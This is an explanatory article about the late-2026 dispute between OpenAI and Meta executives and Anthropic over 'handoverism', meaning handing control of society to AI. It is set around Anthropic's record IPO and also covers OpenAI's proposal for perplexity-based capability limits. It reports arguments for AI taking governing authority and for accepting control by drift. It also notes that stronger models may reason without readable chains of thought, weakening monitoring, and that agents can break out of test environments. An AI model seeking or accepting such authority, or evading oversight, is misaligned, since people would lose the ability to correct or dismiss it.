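# OpenAI and Meta against Anthropic on human control of AI, around Anthropic's November 2026 IPO

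## The Anthropic IPO and the dispute that surrounded it

In November 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, argued publicly that people should not let very capable AI systems run society. Axios reported that they had Anthropic in mind, which had just held the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his rivals were engaged in commercial and political positioning.

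All three companies are frontier labs, meaning they develop the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. It is still private but plans to go public in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and earns most of its revenue from advertising. Wang joined Meta in 2025 from Scale AI, a training data supplier he co-founded. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells them largely to businesses. Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others founded it in San Francisco in 2021, after leaving OpenAI. It is the first company to go public with frontier models as its whole business, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Google also runs a search engine, Meta runs social networks, and SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, launches rockets.

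### What the argument is about

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that recent breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced people inside the industry that it is close. Many of them expect it to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems with little human involvement. After a close reading of the document Anthropic wrote for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

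A handover would mean humanity giving AI lasting authority over society's major decisions, by choice or by drift. A parliament that voted to let an AI system set the national budget would be choosing one. Drift is harder to spot. Officials might accept a system's advice year after year until none of them knew enough to refuse it, even though nobody had voted for that. Critics call the belief that a handover will happen, or should happen, handoverism. The label covers people who want a handover as well as those who only expect one and may dread it.

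The critics want to protect human agency, people's power to decide their own future, individually and through their institutions. Automating tasks need not threaten it. A car that drives itself across town, or a program that writes another program, completes a particular job and holds no authority over society. But there is no sharp line between automating tasks and giving AI that authority. Mills found that supporters of giving AI more power often start from self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the machine is clearly the safer driver. A large part of the companies' disagreement is about whether the same reasoning applies to government.

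### The share sale

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which those shares trade on an exchange. The company and its banks set a single offering price for everyone who buys in the sale. Once trading begins the next morning, the market sets the price.

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document describing the company to potential investors, on 26 October 2026. On 10 November it began its roadshow, a series of meetings with investors, and offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). By Sunday 15 November investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (2026). On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). The market was weak at the time, and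 the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, had fallen 13% since early October. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion or so that investors had expected over the summer.

The IPO's 980 million shares, at $83 each, raised about $81 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. The banks also bought all 147 million extra shares available under their option, and Anthropic (2026) reported a final total of about $93.5 billion when the sale closed on 20 November. SpaceX's total had also grown, to $86.2 billion, after its banks sold extra shares, so Anthropic holds the record with or without the extra shares. About $91.6 billion went to the company, and the other $2 billion or so went to its seven co-founders, who sold part of their holdings.

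In a private sale alongside the IPO, seven business partners bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. That brings the total to $119.5 billion. Several smaller totals are still reported, and most of them are correct for what they count. Oreskovic's $79.4 billion leaves out the co-founders' shares. The $107.3 billion in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) adds the private sale to the original $81 billion, before the banks used their option.

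The new shareholders got little control for their money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the first version of the prospectus, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, can appoint and remove a majority of the board. The co-founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Anthropic asked buyers to try "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms".

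Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on Thursday 19 November. The first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offering price of $83. The shares slipped to about $107 by midday and closed at $97.17, which was 17% above the offering price and 13% below the first trade.

### Why the same company was worth $1.3 trillion, $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion

Reporters valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion on 18 November and at more than $2 trillion around noon on the 19th. That evening, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave the lower figure in its headline, while *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, gave roughly $1.75 trillion at the same closing price. The $1.5 trillion and $1.3 trillion figures seem to imply that Anthropic lost $200 billion of value on a day when its shares rose 17%.

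A valuation is the share price times the number of shares. Nobody disputes the prices, so the number of shares must differ, and dividing gives it back:

- $1.5 trillion ÷ $83 ≈ 18.1 billion shares
- $1.3 trillion ÷ $97.17 ≈ 13.4 billion shares

Both numbers have a basis in the final prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, a financial newsletter, took the share counts from it on the first day of trading. Anthropic would have 13.22 billion shares in issue after the sale, or 13.37 billion if the banks used their whole option, as they did. Adding the shares that staff and others have a right to receive later brings the count to 18.14 billion. A valuation on that wider count is called fully diluted. The three prices and the two counts give six valuations:

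| Share price | Issued shares only (13.37 billion) | Fully diluted (18.14 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offering price) | $1.11 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.30 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $1.49 trillion | $2.02 trillion |

The $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion figures are fully diluted, while the $1.3 trillion figure for the first close counts only issued shares. The Financial Times labelled its figure of $1.49 trillion as fully diluted, but most headlines didn't say which count they used. The two counts can produce the same number, since issued shares at the first trade also come to $1.49 trillion. On 10 November, ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) had already put the company at about $1.3 trillion. That figure fits a fully diluted count at the middle of the price range then on offer and is unrelated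 to the $1.3 trillion of the first close.

The gap between the two counts is nearly 5 billion shares, and the largest single holder of claims in it is Amazon. Amazon had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, loans that the lender can turn into shares. The notes carry $6.2 billion of principal and convert at about $3.37 a share, a price fixed long before the IPO, which makes them worth 1.84 billion shares. A cap on Amazon's ownership, at 12%, let only about 293 million of those shares come into being at the IPO. The other 1.55 billion will follow in stages as room opens under the cap, unless Anthropic ends up repaying that part in cash. Most of the remaining gap belongs to staff. The prospectus of 10 November listed options on 1.77 billion shares and another 1.03 billion share units that had yet to vest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range*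 (2026). (The fully diluted count includes fewer than 1.77 billion for the options, because staff must pay to use them and the standard method assumes that the company spends their money on buying shares back.)

Amazon's notes also explain most of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. That part of the loss involved no cash. Anthropic records the notes as a debt at their current value, so the amount it appears to owe Amazon rises with the value of its own shares.

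The fully diluted valuation is more useful for deciding whether $83 is a good price, because each new share reduces the fraction of the company that existing shares represent. The lower figure gives a closer comparison with Apple or Microsoft, whose market values normally count only issued shares. Neither figure establishes what the business is worth. New Constructs, a research firm, had suggested in October that it might be worth as little as $144 billion, Constantin reported.

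### The order of events

The argument over human control ran alongside the sale for about five weeks. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, and its president, Greg Brockman, also took part, as did the writer Ruxandra Teslo. Altman spoke at DealBook, the New York Times's annual business conference.

| Date (2026) | Event | Stage of the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Ball lectures at Harvard | Four days before Anthropic files its prospectus |
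| 11 November | Teslo publishes her essay | Second day of the roadshow |
| 18 November | Altman speaks at DealBook | Anthropic sets the price at $83; no trading yet |
| 19 November | First trading day | Shares open at $111.50 and close at $97.17 |
| 22 November | Wang posts on X | Three days after trading began, two after the sale closed |
| 25 November | Axios publishes its report; Amodei replies | Fifth day of trading |
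| 30 November | Altman and Brockman publish a post | Eleven days after trading began |

Altman spoke before Anthropic's shares began trading, and Wang wrote three days after. A reader of the Axios report could take both for reactions to a company that was already public, because Mills quoted Wang first, gave no date for the post, and placed Altman's remarks only "earlier this month".

The dates limit how much either statement could have affected the sale. By the Sunday when Wang posted, Anthropic already had its money and the banks had taken their extra shares, so the post could at most have moved the price of shares that other people now owned. Altman's remarks came on the day Anthropic set its price, but by the previous Sunday investors had already ordered nearly seven times the number of shares on offer. Ball's lecture came before there was a public prospectus, though Ball could still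 have had the IPO in mind, as investors had been discussing Anthropic's likely valuation since the summer.

Anthropic was also in the news that week for reasons other than the sale. According to Mills, Wang's post was a reflection on superintelligence after Anthropic's breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem, which would have been a reason to write even without an IPO. The company also had critics besides rival executives. On 18 November, the day of Altman's remarks, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day trading began.

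## The case for letting AI decide, and how it came to be called handoverism

Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, made a case for handing control to AI in an October 2026 essay, "Against Against Handover". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the first of three newsletters on the subject, summarised the distinction behind his case. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, and think these may be best served by putting aligned AIs, whose goals match what people want from them, in positions of control. Almost everyone in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, rejects successionism, but Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

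### From safer cars to a duty to hand over

The argument usually starts with a single field such as medicine or driving. Mills reported the thinking of Amodei and others as follows: when AI clearly outdoes people at curing diseases or averting disasters, keeping control away from it stops making sense and may even be immoral. In steps:

1. In some field, AI comes to make better decisions than people do.
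2. Those better decisions save lives.
3. People who refuse to use the AI therefore let others die who could have lived.
4. So refusing is wrong.

If human drivers in some country kill 40,000 people a year, and driverless cars would kill a tenth as many over the same distance, replacing every human driver would save 36,000 lives a year. Driving also endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, so it isn't a purely private choice. On those numbers, it is hard to deny that people should drive far less, if at all.

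But driving has several features that make the conclusion easy to accept. Everyone agrees that a good trip is one where the passengers arrive and nobody gets hurt. The evidence comes from millions of trips. If a software update makes the cars dangerous, a regulator can take them off the road and people can go back to driving. The passenger still chooses the destination. Step 4 also depends on an unstated assumption that people lose nothing of comparable importance when they stop driving. Most people would probably accept that for driving.

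### What changes when the field is government

Cutting every speed limit to 20 miles an hour would save many lives, but governments don't do it because people also want to get to work. An AI system could forecast the deaths at each speed limit far better than any transport ministry, but the forecast would not settle how many hours of travel a life is worth. That depends on what people want, and they disagree. Much of what a parliament argues about likewise involves disagreement about goals as well as the means of reaching them, so there is no agreed measure, like deaths per mile, by which the AI could be the better decider in step 1.

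A defender can reply that a superintelligence might work out what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. AI safety researchers call this coherent extrapolated volition. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denied that anybody has one. According to Zhou, every person and every group is a coalition of wills struggling for control, and any arrangement that ended the struggle for good would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Elected governments disappoint the losing side too, so the objection does not show that an AI would govern worse than people do. But the losing side can compete again at the next election, so the strength of the objection depends largely on whether the AI's authority is permanent.

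Even if an AI is very likely to be good, people need more confidence in it to give it power permanently than to give it a trial. Suppose they are 95% confident that a system would govern well. If they are wrong, they will have one bad year if they can dismiss it after a year, but bad government indefinitely if they can never dismiss it. That confidence could justify a trial and still be far too low for a permanent handover.

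It is also unclear where the 95% would come from. A car's reliability can be measured over millions of trips, but there is only one human civilisation, and good behaviour by a system that people can still switch off is weak evidence about one that they can't. Alexander tries to deal with this by saying that people should hand over only after determining, to their own satisfaction, that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, doubted that anyone could ever determine this. Without a way to determine alignment, the argument supports at most a conditional promise to hand over later.

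Waiting also does irreversible harm, because patients die before a cure arrives. But a society that waits can still hand over control to AI the next year, and it can't reverse that decision once it has made it. This favours waiting, unless waiting is itself likely to end in catastrophe.

The move from cars to government could also be gradual. People could repeat the argument about cars for hospitals, then power grids, then policing, and each transfer might look sensible and reversible on its own. Critics told Mills that surrendering even some decisions to superintelligent systems would put humanity on a slippery slope to giving up free will. Nothing in the four steps would stop that progression, because none of them refers to how much authority people have already given away.

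### The forms that AI rule might take

Alexander distinguished five arrangements, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. They differ greatly in how much power people would keep.

"President Claude", named after Anthropic's models, is an aligned AI that wins an election. Voters could presumably remove it at the next election, provided that elections continued and the much cleverer incumbent did not make them a formality. The last newsletter of the series describes Parekh's "Parliament of Angels", in which every person gets an AI representative that votes as that person would after thousands of hours of studying each issue. Parekh thinks this keeps the people in charge. It also partly answers Zhou, because the representatives would continue to disagree and people who lost one vote could win a later one. Whether this counts as a handover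 depends on whether people can overrule or dismiss their representatives.

Two of the names come from political history. A night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and otherwise leaves them alone. Kemalism is the programme of Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemalism and stepped in when elected governments strayed too far from it. By analogy, a Night Watchman AI would keep the peace and do little else, and a Kemalist AI would let people govern themselves within limits it enforced.

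The "God" version goes furthest. People would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was aligned, and then give it the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander prefers this version, though she is not sure she understood the essay correctly. The objections about goals and permanence apply most strongly here, because people would hand over the choice of goals along with everything else and have no way to take it back.

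### Four claims that share a name

Teslo's essay opens with her and a man building AI at one of the big labs, neither of which she names, discussing a future in which a (hopefully benevolent) AI rules over everyone permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but once superintelligence arrives, which he thinks nobody can now prevent, "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go". He added that it was still "much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die.

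Many critics would call him a handoverist, but he does not want a handover. He thinks one is inevitable and would be better than extinction. Other people think a handover would be good, and some think only that somebody should plan for it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who calls the view a "silent consensus", drew part of this distinction when he told Mills, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

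The forecast that a handover is inevitable has two parts, that somebody will build superintelligence and that it will then end up in charge. Competition supports the second part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who finds it easy to oppose a handover in principle. But in roon's experience, the organisations that bet on AI are the ones that succeed, and whatever their original goals, they end up giving more and more of themselves to it. The first part is weaker. Teslo found that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. If a government could stop them, superintelligence is not inevitable, only very hard for a single company to prevent.

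The four-step argument about saving lives supports a different claim, that a handover would be good. It has no bearing on whether one will happen. Someone could accept every step and still expect governments to forbid a handover, or reject every step and still expect one.

Almost everyone who values humanity would agree that a benevolent AI ruler is better than extinction. According to Teslo, many people in San Francisco put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which helps explain why the comparison comes up so often there. But the comparison only helps decide what to do if those are the only two possible outcomes. Mowshowitz points to a third option, not building superintelligent AI, and considers every other alternative to a handover at least as bad as the handover itself.

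People can support planning for a handover without wanting one to happen. Mowshowitz opposes a handover, but argues in *AI #197* (2026) that strong forces will push towards one and that every known alternative looks worse once superintelligence exists. A company that rules out a handover therefore still needs to explain what it will do instead. A few groups have started on the practical side. Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete description of a handover so far. Its scenario includes a deal between the United States and China to avoid a reckless race, and a pause around 2035. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, wants AI companies to report to the government how much of their own development work they have automated.

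### How common the view is

Teslo estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the labs. She had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published, and Parekh, who reported her figures, says she spent her first weeks there talking to people in and around the labs. Her estimate is therefore an impression from conversations rather than a survey result, and a newcomer asking about the future of humanity probably hears more from people with dramatic views than from others.

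Who the estimate includes matters as much as its size. Parekh's phrase is "some version", and Teslo's range runs from people who would welcome a benevolent superintelligence to people who are resigned to one as a way to avoid something worse. The lab employee at the start of her essay would presumably be included. But Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cited the estimate on 5 December as the share of the AI safety community that supports handover. That is a stronger claim, and it would not describe the lab employee.

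Connor Williams had reached a similar conclusion in October by looking at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In an essay on the "handoff question", Williams described handoverism as "mainstream" among effective altruists. Williams thinks this matters because the movement has great influence in AI safety organisations and in the frontier labs, above all Anthropic. Williams sees other ideologies in the AI world as friendly to a handover too, but thinks effective altruism stands out. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published on 19 November, went further, arguing that the movement had grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing its members and everyone else over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead.

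Williams defines handoverism as the belief that humanity *should* give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Teslo's estimate also includes people who merely expect that to happen, so it can't confirm Williams's finding. "Mainstream" is also vague, since it could mean that most members of a movement hold a view, or that a minority hold it and nobody finds them strange. Ball told Mills that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions described a consensus among some of its employees. These accounts make it likely that the view is common among people who work on AI, but they don't show how many actually want a handover. Even a large number would not make them right, and Teslo remarks that being close to a technology does little to help people predict its effects on society.

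### How the word spread

Critics made the word "handoverism" famous, but Parekh traces it to the AI safety community and thinks Alexander's sympathetic definition is the clearest. In October the argument was still largely between people who already followed the subject. In an essay of 11 November, Teslo explained handoverism to outsiders and asked them to take it seriously as a sincere belief rather than dismiss it as marketing.

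Bill Gurley, a veteran venture capitalist, brought the term to investors. On 16 November, two days before Anthropic set its offering price, he posted on X that everyone thinking about AI needed to know it. The post had about 136,000 views when Parekh reproduced it four days later. Gurley wrote that many people in AI believe that humanity "should—or inevitably will" give AI control of the world, so his definition covered both those who want a handover and those who expect one. Like Teslo, he quoted a 2025 interview in which Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's co-founders, spoke of a "handoff", which linked the term to the company then selling its shares. Gurley also wanted founders and regulators to disclose where they stood on giving AI control. Parekh supported the request, noting that Anthropic's filing already discussed risks to humanity but not what outcome its founders wanted.

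The New York Times took up the subject around the first day of trading. On the evening of 19 November, Teslo posted that she had told the paper's reporter that AI reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth, because for the first time the stated goal of a technology is to reduce human agency. The reporter had asked whether people in San Francisco realised how strong the backlash against technology was in the rest of the country. Later that night, Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, rejected Ball's claim of a silent consensus.

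Altman had spoken at DealBook the day before, two days after Gurley's post. The remarks Mills quoted from him are about people's "agency over the future" and do not include the new word. Wang's post on 22 November did use "handover", in quotation marks.

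## OpenAI's position: people must stay in control

Altman appeared at DealBook on 18 November with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman said that people in Silicon Valley increasingly talk about a gradual handover to AI as something that will or should happen, and that he and Brockman both thought it a "terrible idea". The fullest account of these remarks is in Ukrainian, in *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди* by Сизов (2026). Altman wanted to prevent accidental handovers as well as deliberate ones, and thought that the pressure on OpenAI and what other companies might try to do made this difficult.

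Mills also quoted Altman, without an exact date, as wanting people to have "the agency over the future". The remark may not come from DealBook, since neither Сизов nor Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quoted it from there, and Altman had been making the same point elsewhere. On 4 November, Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) covered his view that people must not surrender decisions to advanced AI. In TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, losing control of the future is one of two ways he thought AI could go "really wrong". If the "agency" remark dates from early November, Altman made it before Anthropic's roadshow began.

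Altman had held this view for months by then. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026), and he made a similar case to the UN Security Council in September. In the August interview he said he feared that a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say. OpenAI counts that as a loss of human control too, even though humans would still give the orders.

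Altman and Brockman agree on the aim but differ on the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Brockman talked about monitoring at DealBook. Researchers can now read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works on a task. But InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім штучному інтелекту* (2026) reported that stronger models can increasingly do complicated work without writing much down, so Brockman expects OpenAI to need new methods.

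### Ball's argument from power

Dean Ball's team at OpenAI, Strategic Futures, studies how a free society could preserve people's rights and agency once AI is very capable. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) started from the old observation that rulers depend on the people they rule. A president who orders troops to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to do it. The state also needs officials to run it and workers whose wages it can tax. If enough of these people refuse to cooperate, the government has to bargain with them.

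AI could remove that dependence. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, software could replace officials, and data centres could produce the revenue that now comes from people's work. Ball concluded that people could keep voting and still be losing power, because rulers would no longer need them.

The argument applies even to a robot army that does exactly what a few generals tell it to do, so it requires neither a superintelligence nor a disobedient AI. It also applies to some milder forms of AI rule. Alexander's "President Claude" would have to win elections, but if machines had already replaced the soldiers and officials, it would leave office after a defeat only if it chose to.

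Ball took up the industry's own expectations in the Harvard lecture of 22 October. As The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported it, the reasoning he attributed to the industry goes like this:

1. AI will eventually exceed human intelligence and ability.
2. It will then be better suited than people to run companies and governing bodies.
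3. So it will take more and more control of them.

Ball thinks people in the industry accept the conclusion "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it would be good. That would explain why the consensus is silent. People rarely argue for something they regard as bound to happen, so nobody has to defend the weakest step, from 2 to 3. Even if an AI could judge court cases better than any judge, somebody would have to appoint it and the law would have to allow it, and a country could still require human judges in its constitution.

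Ball's evidence against inevitability comes from the labour market. He said that if someone had described today's AI systems to a believer in the consensus five or ten years ago, the believer would probably have predicted far more joblessness and human disempowerment than there is now. This is decent evidence that ability turns into control more slowly than believers assumed, but weaker evidence about the eventual outcome. Someone who predicted in 1900 that cars would replace horses within ten years would have been wrong about the timing, but cars did eventually replace horses.

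Ball admitted that he could be wrong. He said liberalism might have to give up many of its basic principles if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those run by people. Suppose two freight companies bid for the same contracts, and at one of them a human manager has to approve every price. If the other company's AI sets prices just as well and much faster, that company will win most of the contracts. Customers only want cheap freight, but their choices eventually leave AI running the freight business. This is the mechanism roon described. Ball's case depends on people who work with AI staying competitive with AI that works alone, or on laws that protect them when they don't.

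What he proposes instead is partly an attitude. He wants people to use AI to extend their own abilities and become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded", and he complained that the industry has no positive vision of future institutions. The principles he published in August are more specific:

- People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even where this costs some security or economic growth.
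- Human institutions should keep primacy in directing world affairs, though they may have to change a great deal.
- When an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders, it should be possible to trace the action to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation.
- A few serious risks require collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible.

Under the first principle, a country could require human managers in freight and accept higher prices, but its companies would then have to compete with companies from countries without such a rule. Traceability lets an injured bystander find out whom to sue, but the person responsible may have understood the AI's decision no better than the bystander did.

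OpenAI published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on 18 November, the day of Altman's remarks at DealBook. In an author's note, Ball says the views are his own and not necessarily those of OpenAI or its other employees. The essay shows what one senior employee thinks and what OpenAI is willing to publish on its website, but it doesn't commit the company to anything.

### The proposal of 30 November

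On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made a proposal on OpenAI's behalf in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They consider it imperative to build smarter AI for science, medicine and cyber defence, among other things. They also think competition between companies gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

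They want limits mainly because alignment may not be enough. Even if AI were perfectly aligned, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They disagree here with Alexander, who would hand over control once people were satisfied that the AI was aligned.

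Suppose an aligned AI recommends new banking rules so intricate that no economist can follow them. The finance minister can still refuse, but her only basis for a decision is the AI's good record, so she approves. Perfect alignment does nothing to prevent this kind of handover by drift.

A defender of handover can answer that people already rely on experts they can't follow. This reply works only while some people can still understand what the most capable systems are doing. Patients let surgeons operate on them without checking the surgeons' reasoning, but other surgeons can check it and testify against a bad surgeon. If a system were far beyond every human, only another AI could check its work, and people would need some way to know that the second AI was reliable.

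Altman and Brockman derive two principles for shared standards from this. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that a lab should have to demonstrate that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which was Brockman's concern at DealBook.

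The second principle would shift the burden of proof from governments to labs. Today, a government that wants to stop a training run would normally have to show that the run is dangerous. Under the proposal, the lab would have to show that the run is safe enough, and it would have to wait if nobody could tell either way.

But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be. Without a limit, no lab would have to do anything differently. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the post, called the principles a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That fairly describes their effect so far, but it wouldn't if the labs agreed on a number, because the second principle would then block any lab that couldn't demonstrate its safeguards.

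The words "relative to people" could also make a limit very loose if human abilities include what people can do with AI's help. Each better model would then make people more capable, raising the limit and permitting an even better model. If that help doesn't count, the limit would hardly move for decades, because unaided human intelligence changes slowly.

Altman and Brockman left it to society, rather than OpenAI alone, to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. That fits their position that people should keep the big decisions. But no parliament or international body has a procedure for deciding this, and OpenAI could reach the relevant level of capability before such a procedure exists.

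They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that "this is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make." Taken literally, it is a strong promise for a company whose investors expect it to build the most capable AI it can. It is also easy to make, because every lab can believe that its own way of building superintelligence keeps people in control. Without a numerical limit to check, outsiders would have trouble telling whether a lab had broken the promise until control was already gone.

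OpenAI has also left itself some room to depart from the goal. It wrote in *Our principles* that it could imagine periods when it would have to trade off some empowerment, which is hard to reconcile with the core belief that AI should maximise empowerment. The same document does support waiting, since OpenAI expects that it will at times need to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds.

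### Perplexity as a measure of progress

Limits need a unit. Amodei had called in September for the labs to slow down together, but nobody had agreed on how to measure their speed, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) pointed out. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, and eight days later Altman and Brockman adopted the proposal, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". (The AI search engine called Perplexity has nothing to do with it.)

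During pretraining, the main stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen before. Suppose two models read the same four tokens of a computer program, and we record the probability each model gave to each token before seeing it.

- Model A gave 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/64.
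- Model B gave 1/2 every time, which makes 1/16.

The perplexity is the fourth root of the product's reciprocal, because there are four tokens. It is about 2.83 for Model A (the fourth root of 64) and 2 for Model B (the fourth root of 16), so Model B is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the cross-entropy loss, which is 1.04 for Model A and 0.69 for Model B.

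Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this number is close to the source of everything else a model can do. In his account, pretraining produces the intelligence, and most other techniques only harness it. He also described pretraining as training a compressor, which is mathematically the same as a predictor. A token takes one bit to store if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and two bits if the probability was 1/4. Model A would need six bits for the four tokens, and Model B would need four. To compress a text that well, a model has to learn regularities in it, which in a computer program include what the program is supposed to do.

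Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, measured on a collection of its internal source code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) listed the main ones. The last two columns of the table below convert them, assuming the usual natural logarithm.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
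| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

These small differences compound because they apply to every token. Over a program of 1,000 tokens, a model scoring 0.76 gives the true text a probability about 10^65 times as high as a model scoring 0.91 does. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's scores had improved much faster in 2026, and that another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If so, labs that want a limit have little time to agree on one.

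The labs could apply the second principle using a score that they could all measure. If they agreed on a threshold of 0.70, a number chosen here only as an example, any lab could train a model down to 0.71 but would have to demonstrate its safeguards before training one to 0.69.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over the obvious alternative, a limit on computing power. Labs keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips, so a lab could stay under such a limit while its models kept improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted a member of the evaluation group METR, posting as Tenobrus, who made this point but was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing. Mowshowitz considered it a good candidate for one such metric and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors, a drawback Pachocki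 himself had acknowledged.

The biggest weakness is that a lab at the limit could keep making its systems more capable by giving them more time to think, better tools, or more copies of themselves to work with. Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. A model that thinks for an hour can solve problems it would fail if it had to answer at once, yet its perplexity is the same. Safety researchers worry about the abilities gained this way at least as much as about prediction, because agents that break out of a test environment do it by taking actions.

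Comparing labs is also difficult in practice. Other companies can't measure their models on OpenAI's private code unless OpenAI shares it, and then a lab could train on that code to improve its score without building a more capable model. Labs also divide text into tokens differently, and one that split the same program into twice as many tokens would have roughly half the loss per token. A trusted outsider, whom someone would have to appoint, could probably solve both problems by keeping a secret collection of text and measuring the loss per character.

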